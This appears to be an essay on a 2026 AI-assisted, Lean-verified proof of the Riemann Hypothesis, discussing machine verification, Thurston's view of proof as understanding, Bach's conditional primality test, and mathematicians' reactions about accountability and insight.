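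Agreement among checkers does not guarantee that a proof is correct, because checkers can share a fault, as the false Collatz disproof showed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once, but shared faults make that more likely than it sounds. The correctness proof for con-leche and con-ron is a better safeguard than agreement alone.

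A model that never made a mistake would presumably deserve as much confidence as a kernel. To find out whether a model was that reliable, people would have to test it on proofs they had already checked some other way, most likely with a kernel.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The loop invariant for the summing program proves that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, but it doesn't show where the formula comes from. A different proof writes the numbers in a row, with the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. Both proofs are valid, but the second also explains the formula and suggests how to add up 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

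William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, thought this kind of understanding was the purpose of mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. He believed the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that one existed, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth.

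Thurston had seen correct theorems damage a field. As a young man, he proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, partly because they expected him to finish it and partly because his papers did not convey how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and many people built on them.

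In Thurston's terms, the bare truth of the Riemann Hypothesis was not much of a surprise, since mathematicians had widely assumed it for decades, as Understanding AI notes. But a proof matters even without understanding, because many published theorems begin with "if the hypothesis is true". Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if the generalised version holds, any number n that is not prime must fail the Miller–Rabin test for some base up to 2(ln n)². One can therefore prove that a 100-digit number is prime by trying about 106,000 bases in order, with no random choices. This has little practical effect because there are faster ways to prove that numbers are prime, but anyone can use the test without having read Alpöge's argument.

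Mathematicians' reactions in November often combined belief with disappointment. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct while others were still checking it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which he added that one had to be careful that Lean was proving the intended statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understood it. Others quickly treated the question as closed. thezvi lists the mathematician Daniel Litt as having lost an even-odds bet about whether a proof would appear by the end of 2026.

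The Association for Human Mathematics was much more hostile. Mathematicians founded it in September, and its members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. The association's *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, accuses AI companies of putting technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. It also claims that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct".

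The classification of finite simple groups does not meet a standard of full certainty either, and the checks made over the following days gave stronger grounds for belief than most journal proofs ever get. The complaint about understanding was accurate, and checking in Lean could not resolve it. The association's concern about accountability is partly justified. In the same news report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Readers expect an author to have checked the argument, and the kernel could do that here. It cannot answer their questions or say which ideas came from earlier work, which they also expect of an author.

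Some philosophers would not call what Lean checked a "proof". According to the magazine's introduction to *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. Mathematicians may adopt this definition, but it does not affect whether the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and they would still need another word for what Lean checked.

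A certified proof can also be the start of an explanation. Readers of the compact version know they will not spend months on an argument that turns out to be wrong. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

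Whether this happens often will depend on how much time mathematicians have and what their profession rewards. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes a September letter in which 25 leading mathematicians called solving problems only a "proxy" for understanding. They feared that producing true-or-false answers ever faster would destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Gusev and Bernal Neira report Tao's argument that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. Lean can take over much of the verification, but people still have to decide which of thousands of correct proofs are worth explaining.
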